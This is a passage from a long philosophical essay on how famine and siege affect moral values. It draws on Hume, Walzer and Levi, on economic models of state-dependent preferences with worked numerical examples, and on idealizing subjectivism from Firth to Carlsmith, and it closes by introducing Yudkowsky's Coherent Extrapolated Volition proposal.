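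Mulgan's example shows that Hume's idea of suspension works best for acute scarcity, although an invented society can't show what real people would do. Passengers on a sinking ship can ignore property rights for an hour and respect them again on shore. A society whose shortage will never end can't wait for justice to resume, so it needs rules for living with the shortage. The Arctic peoples who had customs about when the old should die were closer to Mulgan's society than to Hume's besieged city.

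### Required but wrong, or beyond judgement

The American philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that an act can be necessary and still wrong. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) he discusses the British decision to bomb German cities when Britain was fighting almost alone and a Nazi victory seemed close. He calls this a supreme emergency, meaning that the danger is both imminent and exceptional in kind, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people. In such an emergency leaders may have to kill innocent civilians, but the civilians keep their right not to be killed, so the leaders are guilty of violating it. Walzer argues that the emergency had passed well before the bombing reached its height, and that this defence therefore does not cover most of the deaths.

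Some critics find Walzer's view incoherent, because if the leaders had to order the bombing, they can't also have done wrong by ordering it. On the critics' account, the leaders may feel terrible regret but have no reason to feel guilty. A milder case makes Walzer's view easier to accept. Someone who breaks a promise to take a stranger to hospital has done the right thing and still owes an apology to the person who was waiting. Those who kill owe far more, and they can't make amends to the dead. Critics can reply that a person can owe an apology without being guilty.

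Walzer would not have acquitted Dudley, because he gives this permission to political communities and denies it to individuals. He holds that a person in mortal danger may fight an attacker but not kill a bystander. It isn't obvious why a community should have more latitude than the people in it. Walzer answers that a community's survival matters beyond the lives of its present members, and readers who doubt this will probably doubt the whole exception.

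Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, questioned whether anyone is in a position to judge people in such extreme conditions. In *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) he described a "grey zone" of prisoners who cooperated with the camp authorities in return for food or a few more weeks of life. The most extreme case was the Special Squads, whom the SS forced to run the crematoria. Levi asked readers to suspend judgement of these prisoners, because nobody who had not lived through it could know how they would have acted. In the notation used for the besieged family, he doubted that being fed and safe was a condition e fit for judging them. He did not say that the prisoners had done right, and he insisted on the difference between them and their murderers.

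Levi was less lenient with himself. In the summer of 1944, when the prisoners were desperately thirsty, he found a pipe in a cellar that held perhaps a litre of water. He secretly shared the water with his closest friend, Alberto, and kept it from the rest of the squad. Another prisoner, Daniele, guessed what they had done, and after the liberation he asked why they had left him out. Levi described the question as the moral code of civilian life coming back. Decades later he still felt ashamed, and could not decide whether the shame was justified.

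His request is persuasive as advice about blame, but it gives less help to someone at the pipe who has to decide whether to tell Daniele. We can also decline to condemn a prisoner and still think one choice was better than another, as Levi apparently did about the water.

### The loaf again

These answers have different implications for the father who took his neighbour's loaf. The table covers the case where the neighbour had bread to spare. It also applies Walzer's reasoning to a private theft, although Walzer did not.

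| View | What happened to the rule against taking bread | What the father owes after the siege |
|---|---|---|
| Hume | Extreme want switched it off | Apparently nothing |
| Aquinas | The same rule applied, and it never protected surplus food from the starving | Apparently nothing, since the bread became his |
| Grotius | The same rule applied, with an exception that it always contained | The loaf or its value |
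| Coleridge, following Hale | He broke it | Punishment, which mercy may reduce |
| Walzer | He broke it, and had to | An admission of guilt |
| Levi | He may have broken it, but safe outsiders should not pass sentence | Something that perhaps only he can decide |

If the neighbour was starving too, Aquinas and Grotius would agree with Coleridge that the father broke the rule, and only Hume would still say it had stopped applying. If the family merely stopped giving away its Friday loaf, on most of these views it did nothing that needs excusing. Aquinas required people to give from what they had to spare, and by the third month the family had nothing to spare.

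These views are about whether the father did wrong, not about what he and his neighbours believed. A community could hold any of them, or hold one about bread and another about killing. The last column suggests what to look for after the siege to find out which they held. If people quietly replace what they took, they probably think the owner's claim survived the emergency. If they confess to taking it, they think they broke a rule that was still in force. If they do neither, and the owners don't complain, the neighbours may all have come to agree that the rule had lapsed, although some may be keeping quiet in the hope that nobody remembers.

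## Can values be written as functions of circumstance?

The father who took his neighbour's loaf in the third month of the siege would not have taken it the spring before. Either his values changed, or they stayed the same and led him to act differently once bread was scarce. Economists face a similar choice when people start buying different things, and they have formalised both kinds of explanation precisely enough to compare them.

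A function is a rule that takes inputs and returns an output. In V(a, s; e), the notation used for the besieged family, a person's ranking of acts is already a function of the situation being judged and the person's own condition while judging it, but the notation doesn't specify how those inputs affect the ranking. Hardship could change how much good and harm helping does, while the person cares about others as much as before. It could make the person care less for as long as it lasts. Or it could change the person in a way that lasts after it ends.

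### Fixed weights, passing conditions and lasting marks

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), argued that economists should stop explaining behaviour by changes in taste. They proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone, so changes in behaviour must come from changes in prices and incomes. They counted time and skill as part of the price. On their account, a man who listens to a lot of good music acquires skill, which they called "consumption capital", rather than a new taste. Practice makes each hour of listening more rewarding, which lowers the price of musical enjoyment, so he consumes more of it. They explained heroin addiction in the same way. Users want euphoria as much as ever, but past use makes it harder to produce, so they take more of the drug and get less euphoria.

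Stigler and Becker's approach is easy to apply to morality, though they were not writing about it. In a fixed-weight model, the besieged family cares about the old couple next door as much as before, but stops sharing because it would now have to give up too much. Duncker also looked for a change of circumstances behind every change of verdict.

In a condition model, how much a person cares about something can vary with the state they are in. Economists have a theory of this kind for people's own consumption, called state-dependent utility. Utility is a number for how much someone wants an outcome, and the standard theory of choice gives an outcome the same utility whatever else is going on. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) drops that restriction, so a hundred pounds can be worth less to someone when they are ill than when they are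 healthy. *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) tests for this effect among older Americans, using their reports of their own well-being. Extra spending did less for those with more chronic diseases. The working paper's confidence interval for the drop in this benefit ran from 2 to 17 per cent. To apply the idea to famine, we have to assume that hunger can also change how much a person cares about a neighbour, which that study did not examine.

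In a history model, such as Inglehart's account of security in youth, the weight also depends on what the person has been through. In Stigler and Becker's theory, the past can make an act easier or harder for someone, but it can't change how much they want the result.

### A loaf in numbers

Suppose a person gives weight 1 to their own survival and 0.5 to a neighbour's. The person helps when half the neighbour's gain in survival chance is larger than the loss in their own. In peacetime, a gift of bread lowers the giver's chance by 0.001 and raises the neighbour's by 0.01. Half of 0.01 is 0.005, which is more than 0.001, so the person gives. In a siege, the same gift lowers the giver's chance by 0.20 and raises the neighbour's by 0.25. Half of 0.25 is 0.125, which is less than 0.20, so the person keeps the bread, though they care about the neighbour as much as before.

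If hunger had cut the weight to 0.05, the person would also keep the bread, since 0.05 × 0.25 is only 0.0125. We therefore can't tell from the siege loaf whether the weight has fallen, but we can tell from help that puts the person at less risk. Suppose the person could fetch the neighbour's ration, which would still add 0.25 to the neighbour's chance but take only 0.05 from the person's own. Someone with a weight of 0.5 would go (0.125 against 0.05), and someone with a weight of 0.05 would not (0.0125 against 0.05). To learn whether a fallen weight recovers, we have to wait for the siege to end. If it stays at 0.05, the person won't give even the peacetime gift, because 0.05 × 0.01 is 0.0005, less than 0.001.

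| Choice | Cost to self | Gain to neighbour | Fixed weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.05 while starving | Weight of 0.05 that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread before the siege | 0.001 | 0.01 | Gives | Gives | Gives |
| Bread in the siege | 0.20 | 0.25 | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Fetching a ration in the siege | 0.05 | 0.25 | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bread after the siege | 0.001 | 0.01 | Gives | Gives | Keeps |

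Two of the four tests for a changed value were whether a person gives help that takes little effort or sacrifice and whether they return to old habits, and each can mislead. Dividing the burden on the helper by the gain to the recipient gives a ratio of 0.1 for the peacetime loaf, 0.8 for the siege loaf and 0.2 for fetching the ration. A person helps whenever the weight they give to the recipient's gain is above this ratio. Someone who gave bread before the siege and kept it during the siege could therefore have had any constant weight between 0.1 and 0.8. A person whose weight had always been 0.15 would have given the peacetime loaf but refused to fetch the ration, and the refusal would look like a loss of care even though their weight hadn't changed. To show that the weight fell, we would need to know that the person had once helped at a ratio of 0.2 or more, perhaps by nursing a neighbour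 through an infectious disease.

A person can also return to old habits before their values have fully recovered. Suppose the weight falls to 0.05 and then regains a tenth of its remaining loss each year. After one year it is 0.095, and the person still keeps the bread. After two years it is about 0.136, so the gifts start again, although the weight is little more than a quarter of its original value. Neighbours who see the gifts resume may conclude too soon that the siege has no remaining effect.

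A failure to return to peacetime behaviour is also ambiguous, because it can happen even if the weight hasn't changed. Giving away a loaf in peacetime may have meant a loss of only 0.001, because the neighbours would return the favour in a bad month. If nobody returns favours after the siege, the loss might be 0.006, and a person who still gives the neighbours a weight of 0.5 will keep the loaf, because their weighted gain is only 0.005. Guaranteeing repayment would distinguish the two cases by bringing the loss back to 0.001. A person with the old weight would then give the loaf, while a person with a weight of 0.05 still would not.

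Estimating someone's weight therefore takes many choices at different prices. Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2015), in *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?*, collected such choices from 289 people at the University of California, Berkeley, most of them students. Each person made 50 decisions about dividing tokens with an anonymous partner, and a computer varied how much the partner gained for each token the player gave up. Some played in 2004, during a boom, and others in 2010 and 2011, when graduates were getting fewer job offers. On a scale where 0.5 means equal concern for both players and 1 means pure selfishness, the average was 0.78 in the boom and 0.86 in the downturn. It was 0.90 in a version of the game, also played in the downturn, where at least one of the two players had to lose money. In the terms of the bread example, the partner's weight was roughly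 0.28, then 0.16, then 0.11. (The conversion is exact only for players who care about total winnings and not about equality.)

Because the price of giving varied, a higher price in tokens can't explain these differences. A student who expects to be out of work may need the money more, which would raise the real cost of giving, but the partner was usually a student with the same prospects. Different people played in the two periods, so the comparison is weaker evidence that any one person changed. Fisman and colleagues also accept that something other than the recession may have caused the difference. And a student with poor job prospects is not close to starving, so the study shows how one could measure a drop in the weight people give to others, but we can learn little from it about how far famine would lower that weight.

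### Changed weights or changed beliefs

The players at Berkeley knew exactly what their partners would receive, but someone in a siege has to guess how much a gift will help. Suppose one person gives a neighbour's survival a weight of 0.05 and thinks that fetching the ration would add 0.25 to the neighbour's chance. Multiplying the two gives the errand a value of 0.0125. A person with a weight of 0.5 who thinks it would add only 0.025 gets the same value. Both will make the same decision about the errand, however dangerous it is for them, so we can't tell from their choices which of them has mostly stopped caring. The Leningraders who thought bread was wasted on the dying could have been in either position.

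Economists call this the identification problem. In the standard theory, a person values an act by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of what they would get in that state, then adding up the results. As the economist Jacques Drèze explains, probabilities and state-dependent utilities affect choices only through these products. If we double the utilities in one state, halve that state's probability and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the person's choices stay the same.

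*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) illustrates the problem with a well-known example from decision theory. Mrs Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist offers her husband, a surgeon, bets on the outcome to find out what he thinks of her chances. Suppose he thinks her chances are even but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. A bet that pays £100 if she lives is then worth twice as much to him as one that pays £100 if she dies. An observer who assumes that he would enjoy the money equally in both cases will conclude that he gives her a two-in-three chance of living. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he will place no value on a bet that pays out if she dies, and the observer will conclude that he is certain she will live.

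One way around this problem is to look at how people act when the probabilities change. Drèze imagines a sailor who plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores while a storm is building. We can't use his bets alone to separate how likely he thinks he is to lose his mast from how bad he thinks that would be. But he can also take on a crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, or wait for the next day's forecast, and these choices give us some of the missing information. The same method could work in the besieged apartment house. Suppose a doctor whom everyone trusts says that the old man next door will probably live if somebody fetches his ration. A neighbour who had given up hope of saving him should now go, while one who had stopped caring will still stay at home.

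Drèze admits that the conditions for a complete separation are unlikely to hold in most situations. He also has to assume that people's actions don't change how much they want each outcome. That seems reasonable for the sailor and his mast but doubtful when the action is caring for someone, since a woman who starts fetching an old man's bread may grow fond of him.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use more than choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added what a person would prefer if the probabilities were different from the real ones. Drèze and Rustichini's (2000) survey of the field, *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, also suggests using hypothetical preferences when choices are not enough. In practice that means asking people. Samik's explanation of why Arfeq left his mother-in-law behind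 is evidence of this kind, and nobody could have worked it out from Arfeq's actions alone.

Answers can also mislead, because a hypothetical gift requires no sacrifice and a hungry person may say that the old man is dying to justify keeping the bread. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, proposes asking instead about a proxy, a related fact in which the person has no further stake once the main outcome is settled, and inferring the belief from the answers. Tsakas presents the method partly as a way to detect motivated beliefs, which are the main worry here, but it would require patient, well-fed researchers, who are usually absent where people are starving.

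### How to fit anything

Even if we could separate weights from beliefs, a model with enough inputs would fit any conduct. For each occasion in a record of gifts and refusals, we can choose a weight high enough to explain the gift or low enough to explain the refusal. If a family gave bread on Tuesday and kept it on Wednesday, we can let the weight depend on the day of the week, the weather, or a quarrel on the stairs. The resulting function is overfitted, meaning that it matches every choice so far but doesn't help us predict what the family will do on Thursday.

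This is why Stigler and Becker distrusted explanations based on changing tastes. They complained that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", whereas an explanation based on prices must be consistent with the rule that people buy less of something when it costs more. But someone determined to keep tastes fixed can appeal to hidden circumstances just as freely. If a man with a supposed weight of 0.5 refuses to fetch the ration, we can say that he was more tired than he looked, feared infection, or no longer trusted the neighbour to repay him. Each of these might be true. Duncker's hypothesis has the same weakness.

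*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) makes the difficulty clearer. The simplest of its models explains every change of preference by new information. The second also lets people's prior beliefs change, and the third lets their basic desires change as well. Each model can explain whatever the simpler ones can, so the third will always fit past behaviour at least as well as the others. Its good fit is therefore no reason to prefer it unless it also correctly predicts something that the simpler models get wrong.

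A researcher can guard against overfitting by measuring hunger by rations and lost body weight instead of inferring it from bad behaviour, using the same function for everyone on the staircase, and estimating the weights from some choices before predicting others. The fixed-weight model can then be refuted. If a woman helps a neighbour at a price of 0.4 and refuses to help him at 0.2, no single weight can explain both choices. Fisman and colleagues tested their players for similar inconsistencies. About 44 per cent had none, and nearly nine in ten scored above 0.8 on an index where 1 is perfect consistency. So people's giving can be orderly enough to model, at least when they are comfortable and the stakes are small.

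For real famines, we have hardly any of the data these remedies require. Kochina's diary records a few of her husband's choices, but nobody knows how much a handful of millet changed his chances of survival or their daughter's. With so little data, the fixed-weight model is a sensible place to start because it has the fewest parts to adjust. But we shouldn't stop there, because the men in the Minnesota experiment became irritable and withdrawn even when they would have given up very little by being civil. The hatred that some Leningraders felt for the starving is also hard to explain by the scarcity of food. Both cases suggest that hunger changes something in people besides what they must give up to act on their values, even if we can't say by how much.

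### Describing a function and choosing its input

Suppose we overcame all these difficulties and knew that the mother in the besieged flat gives the old couple a weight of 0.5 when she is fed and 0.05 when she is starving. We would then know how she is disposed to act in each condition. A critic could object that the function still doesn't show which weight she ought to act on, or which one other people should treat as her real view.

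The critic is correct, but this counts against the function only if we expected it to determine which weight the mother ought to act on. A fixed weight wouldn't determine that either. Even if hers had been 0.5 all her life, it wouldn't follow that she ought to act on it, since a lifelong miser may have a fixed weight of zero. If she acted on the average of her two weights, 0.275, she would go out to fetch the ration (about 0.069 against 0.05), but taking the average means counting her starving self and her fed self equally, which needs its own defence.

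The function does show that the choice between the two weights matters only for acts priced between 0.05 and 0.5, such as fetching the ration or giving the peacetime loaf. Both weights lead to helping when the price is below 0.05 and to refusing when it is above 0.5. The siege loaf has a price of 0.8, so the mother would keep it on either weight. Keeping bread from a hungry neighbour is the sort of act that makes visitors say morality has collapsed, yet a fed judge and a starving judge agree about it here. They disagree about smaller kindnesses, which visitors are less likely to record.

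These weights describe what moves people to act, which may differ from what they judge right. Dima's choice on the day he ate the millet would imply that he gave very little weight to his daughter's survival, yet he never claimed to be entitled to her food. To represent his moral judgements, we would need a separate function based on what he would say a father in his position should do. Hunger might hardly change that function even if it greatly changed the one describing his conduct.

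We could also ask the mother, once when she is fed and once when she is starving, what weight she thinks she ought to give the old couple. If she answers 0.5 both times, we have good reason to treat the lower weight as an effect of hunger rather than one of her values. Dima's shame while he was still hungry, and the guilt of other Leningraders after they had recovered, suggest that some people would answer this way. But if she says 0.5 when fed and 0.05 when starving, then her view of what she ought to do is also a function of hunger. We could ask which answer she trusts more, but her reply might also depend on whether she was hungry or fed at the time.

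## What circumstances do theories of idealized values assume?

The mother in the besieged flat may give one answer about what she owes the old couple when she is fed and another when she is starving. Many philosophers would accept neither answer as it stands, because they think what matters is what she would care about if she knew more and could think clearly. Joe Carlsmith calls this family of views idealizing subjectivism. On these views, something is valuable for a person if, and because, that person would value it after some suitable idealization. The idealized attitudes are supposed to make the thing valuable, not reveal a value it already had.

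All the main theories of idealized values correct for ignorance. Hunger and fear are harder to correct for, because a starving woman may know everything relevant about her situation and still care less than she used to.

### Calm, informed and otherwise normal

In 1952 the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed understanding moral judgements as claims about how an ideal observer would react. According to a concept page from the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine them all, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. The observer can be anyone who fits this description, so Firth was not asking what the mother herself would value. But his list deals with emotion more directly than later theories do.

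Firth used "dispassionate" to mean free of emotions like jealousy and self-love, which are aimed at particular people as such. The observer can still feel general compassion. But the observer would lack both the mother's terror for her own child, which makes her keep the bread, and her fondness for the old couple, which made her give it away on Fridays.

Firth's list doesn't mention hunger, so whether his ideal judge is fed depends on what "normal" means. The word could mean healthy, which implies being fed, or typical, which in Leningrad in January 1942 meant starving. Firth presumably meant healthy. If so, the assumption that the judge has eaten rests only on the word "normal", and that assumption needs a defence.

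In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt started from each person's own desires. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with the relevant facts and with logic. If the mother keeps her bread because she believes the false rumour that the old couple gets parcels, this process should change her mind. She would still want the bread, because learning the facts would not make her less hungry.

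Brandt also thought that deprivation early in life can leave people with exaggerated desires, which the treatment might weaken. A woman who still fills her cupboards with sugar thirty years after a siege might stop if she thought often enough about how easily she can buy more. But she would need good reason to believe that the shops will stay full, and she may know more about the risk of shortages than her neighbours do because she has lived through one.

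The treatment also works only on people who can respond to facts. Many Leningraders were too apathetic to respond to the dead relatives lying beside them, and telling them the facts again would probably have had little effect. So whether a desire survives exposure to the facts depends partly on how hungry the person is at the time.

David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave more weight to imagination. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first presented in 1989, Lewis (1999) argued that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and the ideal condition to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. This definition of valuing helps separate cravings from values. Dima wanted his daughter's millet, but his shame suggests that he would rather not have wanted it. If so, eating it was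 not one of his values.

People who are full tend to underestimate hunger, as the snack experiment showed, so a fed judge might have to feel something close to hunger to imagine the siege accurately. Lewis's condition of imaginative acquaintance could therefore put the judge closer to the starving person's state than Firth's calm observer is.

Lewis accepted that his theory made value depend on what we are like. He denied that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but added that the theory "comes too close for comfort" to implying it. *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) quotes Lewis's description of his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". If months of hunger under siege changed what everyone in a city was disposed to value, even with everything vividly in mind, Lewis would have to explain why helping the neighbours was still as valuable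 as before.

Hunger may interfere with people's dispositions without replacing them. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), the symposium that includes Lewis's paper, Michael Smith quotes Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness, bodily weakness or despair can make people less motivated to seek something good without making them think it less good. Smith treats this as a failure of rationality, because these conditions wouldn't interfere with a perfectly rational person's motivation. Stocker disagreed, because he thought despair need not be irrational. Smith's view would let us discount a mother's apathy if she still thinks she should fetch the old couple's ration but can't make herself care, though not if she has come to think she owes them nothing.

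### An adviser for a starving woman

The American philosopher Peter Railton distinguished the person who judges from the person whose good is being judged. Metapsychology's review of his collected essays, *Facts, Values, and Norms*, quotes the central thought experiment. An actual person, A, gains unlimited powers of thought and imagination and full factual information, including complete self-knowledge, and becomes A+. Railton then asks what A+ "would want his nonidealized self A to want", which may differ from what A+ wants for himself.

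The extra step is necessary because becoming A+ changes what a person needs. A may need a map that A+, who knows everything, has no use for. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. His informed self, Lonnie-Plus, would want him to want clear fluids. This advice depends on the state of Lonnie's body, even if Lonnie-Plus isn't thirsty.

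In the notation V(a, s; e), the mother's weakness and the empty shelves belong to s, her situation, and the adviser's knowledge and clear head belong to e. The adviser therefore takes her weakness into account, knows that she might collapse on the second landing if she carried bread down four flights of stairs, and may want her to send her nephew instead. If we asked only what the mother would do if she were calm, strong and well informed, we might easily conclude that she should carry the bread herself, because a strong woman could. Unlike Firth's observer, this adviser is a version of the mother and starts from what she cares about.

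But Railton's account still needs to specify whether the adviser is fed or starving. In the passage the review quotes, Railton gives A information and mental powers but doesn't say whether A is hungry. Unlimited powers of thought would rule out the confusion and forgetfulness that hunger causes, but they might leave the mother's concern for the old couple as low as starvation had made it. An adviser who still gave a neighbour's survival the peacetime weight of 0.5 would want her to fetch the couple's ration, while one who kept the starving weight of 0.05 would want her to stay at home, even though both knew every fact about the siege. If we picture the adviser as somebody outside the flat who isn't hungry, we have chosen the fed judge without a reason from the theory.

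The adviser's verdict is also non-moral. Railton's *Facts and values* (2003, a reprint of a 1986 paper) discusses only non-moral goodness, such as what is good for a person. If the mother cares about the old couple, her adviser will take that into account. But she could accept that staying at home is best by her own standards and still ask whether she is wronging them.

### One viewpoint on two lives

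Railton wrote that a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it could fail to engage that person even when they were rational and aware (quoted in Sobel 2017, *How to be a Subjectivist*). The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in a 1995 paper that fully informed advisers fail this kind of test.

Rosati thinks an adviser may need feelings that the person being advised lacks, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper. For example, an adviser must sympathise with your friends to understand how they feel when you keep pointing out their faults. If you lack that sympathy, you may not care what this more sensitive version of yourself recommends. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Similarly, a starving woman might not care about advice from a fed version of herself who still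 has plenty of pity.

Rosati's own standard refers to what people can care about in "ordinary optimal conditions", when they are free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Nobody in the besieged flat is in those conditions, so the standard favours the mother's peacetime concerns over the ones she has in the third month. That preference needs a justification if hunger can teach people something.

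Other philosophers doubt the test itself. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments by Rosati for the view that something can be good for people only if they are capable of caring about it, and concludes that none succeeds. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the related complaint that full-information theories identify people with their current motives and ignore their ideals. Beaulieu treats a person's ideals as part of those motives. If the mother feels nothing for the old couple but still wants to be a good neighbour, her adviser can appeal to that ideal.

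Rosati's second argument is that the adviser may be impossible. You can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person, but a life of sympathy and a life of insensitivity each require a certain character. Someone who could fully appreciate both might lack the stable personality needed to prefer either. Comparing a starving life with a secure one raises the same problem. A secure life is easy partly because the person has never had to wonder about the next meal, and a siege is terrifying partly because the person doesn't know whether it will end.

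The philosopher David Sobel made a similar case in 1994 in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his argument by the writer Gwern, distinguishes two ways an adviser could learn about many lives. A serial adviser lives through one after another and remembers them all, but those memories change how the adviser experiences the later lives. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his example of a first kiss, which nobody can experience as a first kiss after a hundred others. Similarly, a woman who remembered the end of the siege could not relive its third month as she first experienced it.

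An adviser with amnesia avoids this by forgetting each life before starting the next. Each life then feels as it should, but the adviser's verdicts may conflict. During the siege, the adviser may see the mother's peacetime generosity as the luxury of someone who has never gone hungry, and in peacetime may see her conduct in the siege as the effect of an illness. Someone has to weigh these verdicts against each other, which also requires a viewpoint.

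Defenders of full information have several replies. Gwern objects that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, a standard that no moral system could meet. Gwern also describes Stephen Campbell's proposal to compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, as people do with ice cream. Norlin suggests asking only what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Anton Tupa, whom Gwern also discusses, thinks that an adviser can assess a life without taking up the point of view of the person living it.

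These replies work well for large differences, since nobody needs perfect acquaintance with both lives to know that a secure life is better than a starving one. The replies are less convincing about how much of the mother's peacetime generosity came from not knowing what hunger is like, because an adviser with only rough knowledge of both lives could easily miss that.

According to Sobel's 2017 paper, some more recent subjectivists avoid requiring one person to compare all the lives she could lead. They judge each life separately by how strong its desires are and how far it satisfies them. But hunger can remove desires. If the mother stops caring about the old couple, their deaths no longer frustrate anything she wants, and by this measure her life may go better because she lost the concern. Most people would want to know whether the loss was itself bad for her before accepting that result.

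### Is hunger like a flat battery?

The philosopher David Enoch raised a more basic doubt in *Why Idealize?* (2005). If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check your watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would have no such reason to check it. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this second position. They believe that our attitudes make things valuable, so they can't justify idealizing those attitudes by saying that informed attitudes better track a value that exists independently.

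The argument is uncomfortable when applied to the siege, because we tend to think that starvation distorts people's concern for others and makes them care too little. If there is no independent fact about how much the mother should care, it is hard to say by what standard she cares too little.

Theories that rely on people's actual desires often lead to implausible results. For example, a woman may long to marry a man who, unknown to her, will make her miserable. Enoch doesn't conclude that subjectivists should rely on actual desires, but he thinks they idealize to avoid such results, and that a theory needs a better reason than getting the answers its supporters wanted. Lewis suggests that idealizing only continues what we already do when we try to imagine an option more fully before choosing. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it helps them discover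 values that exist anyway. He allows that his argument doesn't rule out theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

Sobel's main answer is that idealization does have an independent fact to get right, but this fact is about the option, not its value. If I want something only because I misunderstand what it is like, in one sense I don't want that thing at all. Better information makes my desire more truly a desire for its object. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers have people cleanse their palates between flavours and keep them comparably hungry. The organisers can design this test without knowing which flavour anyone ought to prefer. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

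Sobel's reply gives subjectivists a good reason to correct false beliefs, such as the rumour about the parcels, and to remedy ignorance, such as a comfortable person's ignorance of hunger. It gives them much less reason to discount the starving mother's view, because she knows what the siege is like, probably better than anyone outside it. In the tasting, keeping people comparably hungry makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't settle whether everyone should come before or after lunch.

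In the 2017 paper, Sobel says that a good procedure should bring out a person's genuine concerns, and that it would be arbitrary to favour the desires people have on Tuesdays, or on heroin. Hunger is a large part of the situation the mother has to judge, while heroin isn't part of what its user has to judge, so starvation is less like heroin than it might seem. Anyone who wants to exclude the attitudes she has when hungry as not really hers will need evidence about her, such as shame or regret, because the accuracy of her beliefs doesn't show whether those attitudes are hers.

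### Two extrapolations of one woman

In 2021 Carlsmith, who had been inclined to accept idealizing subjectivism, argued that different ways of idealizing the same person could lead to different values, and that nothing would make one of them the right one. We could make a simple robot with a single programmed goal cleverer and better informed while keeping that goal fixed. Humans instead have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, which idealization is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. We can't test the procedure by checking whether it has preserved the person's "true" values, because those values don't exist until it has finished.

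Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should an altruist's idealized self have read it? An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing beforehand, but will say after reading it that it revealed something important. Being fully informed about starvation could change someone's values in the same way. If imagining it vividly enough made the mother care less about her neighbours, she might have gained an insight into what survival requires, or she might have suffered the same damage that hunger does. We could not tell which by learning more facts about food or neighbours.

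The order in which she learned things could matter too. If she first dwelt on the old couple's kindness, she might see the siege as a test of loyalty. If she first learned what it is like to watch a child starve, she might see the same kindness as something people can manage only in good years. Carlsmith thinks such differences could remain even after a person has learned everything.

Carlsmith gives several reasons why letting the mother choose the procedure may not solve the problem. People are often as divided about how to reflect as about what to value. It is also unclear why her preference about procedures should overrule the other things she cares about, since both are her own attitudes. And if her present preferences settle the matter, her choice of procedure can't be mistaken, yet people sometimes reject a method of reflection because of where it leads.

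The siege adds another reason, since her preferences about procedures may change with her hunger. In the spring before the war she might say, "If I am ever starving, ignore what I think then." In the third month of the siege she might tell us to ignore what she thought before she knew what hunger was. Each instruction protects the values she has when she gives it. We could ask instead which procedure she would choose once idealized, but we would already need a procedure to idealize her. Carlsmith points out that almost any process can produce a person who approves of it. Even someone brainwashed into new values may approve of the brainwashing.

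Suppose we extrapolate the mother's values twice, once from that spring and once from the third month, and give both versions of her the same facts. If hunger has only hidden her concern for the old couple, both versions might reach the same values. But many Leningraders felt guilt only once they had food again, which suggests that facts alone may not be enough. An idealization that added knowledge without ending their hunger could have left them as numb as before. If we also feed the mother, the two versions will probably have more similar values, but we will have chosen the fed condition for both.

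Carlsmith considers the hope that different procedures will converge, but he also thinks we can tolerate a good deal of disagreement between them. Even if they disagree, an option can be a mistake for a person when every plausible version of that person rejects it. If the two versions of the mother ended with weights of 0.5 and 0.05, both would reject giving away the siege loaf, but they would disagree about fetching the ration.

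For cases like that, Carlsmith proposes treating idealized selves as advisers whom a person may listen to or overrule. He thinks that people have to decide at some point what to stand for, and that no fact about what they would think in other circumstances can settle this for them. The mother could hear from both versions of herself and then decide whether to pick up the old couple's ration card. Someone extrapolating her values on her behalf could not leave the decision to her and would have to choose which version to listen to.

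## What happens when the values of all humanity are extrapolated?

Even when we extrapolate only one woman's values, it is hard to choose between the fed and the starving mother. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes extrapolating the values of everyone alive. People would program a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. Yudkowsky thought that programmers had no right to impose their own morality on everyone else, and that any short list of principles would leave out most of what people care about. People usually call his proposal CEV.

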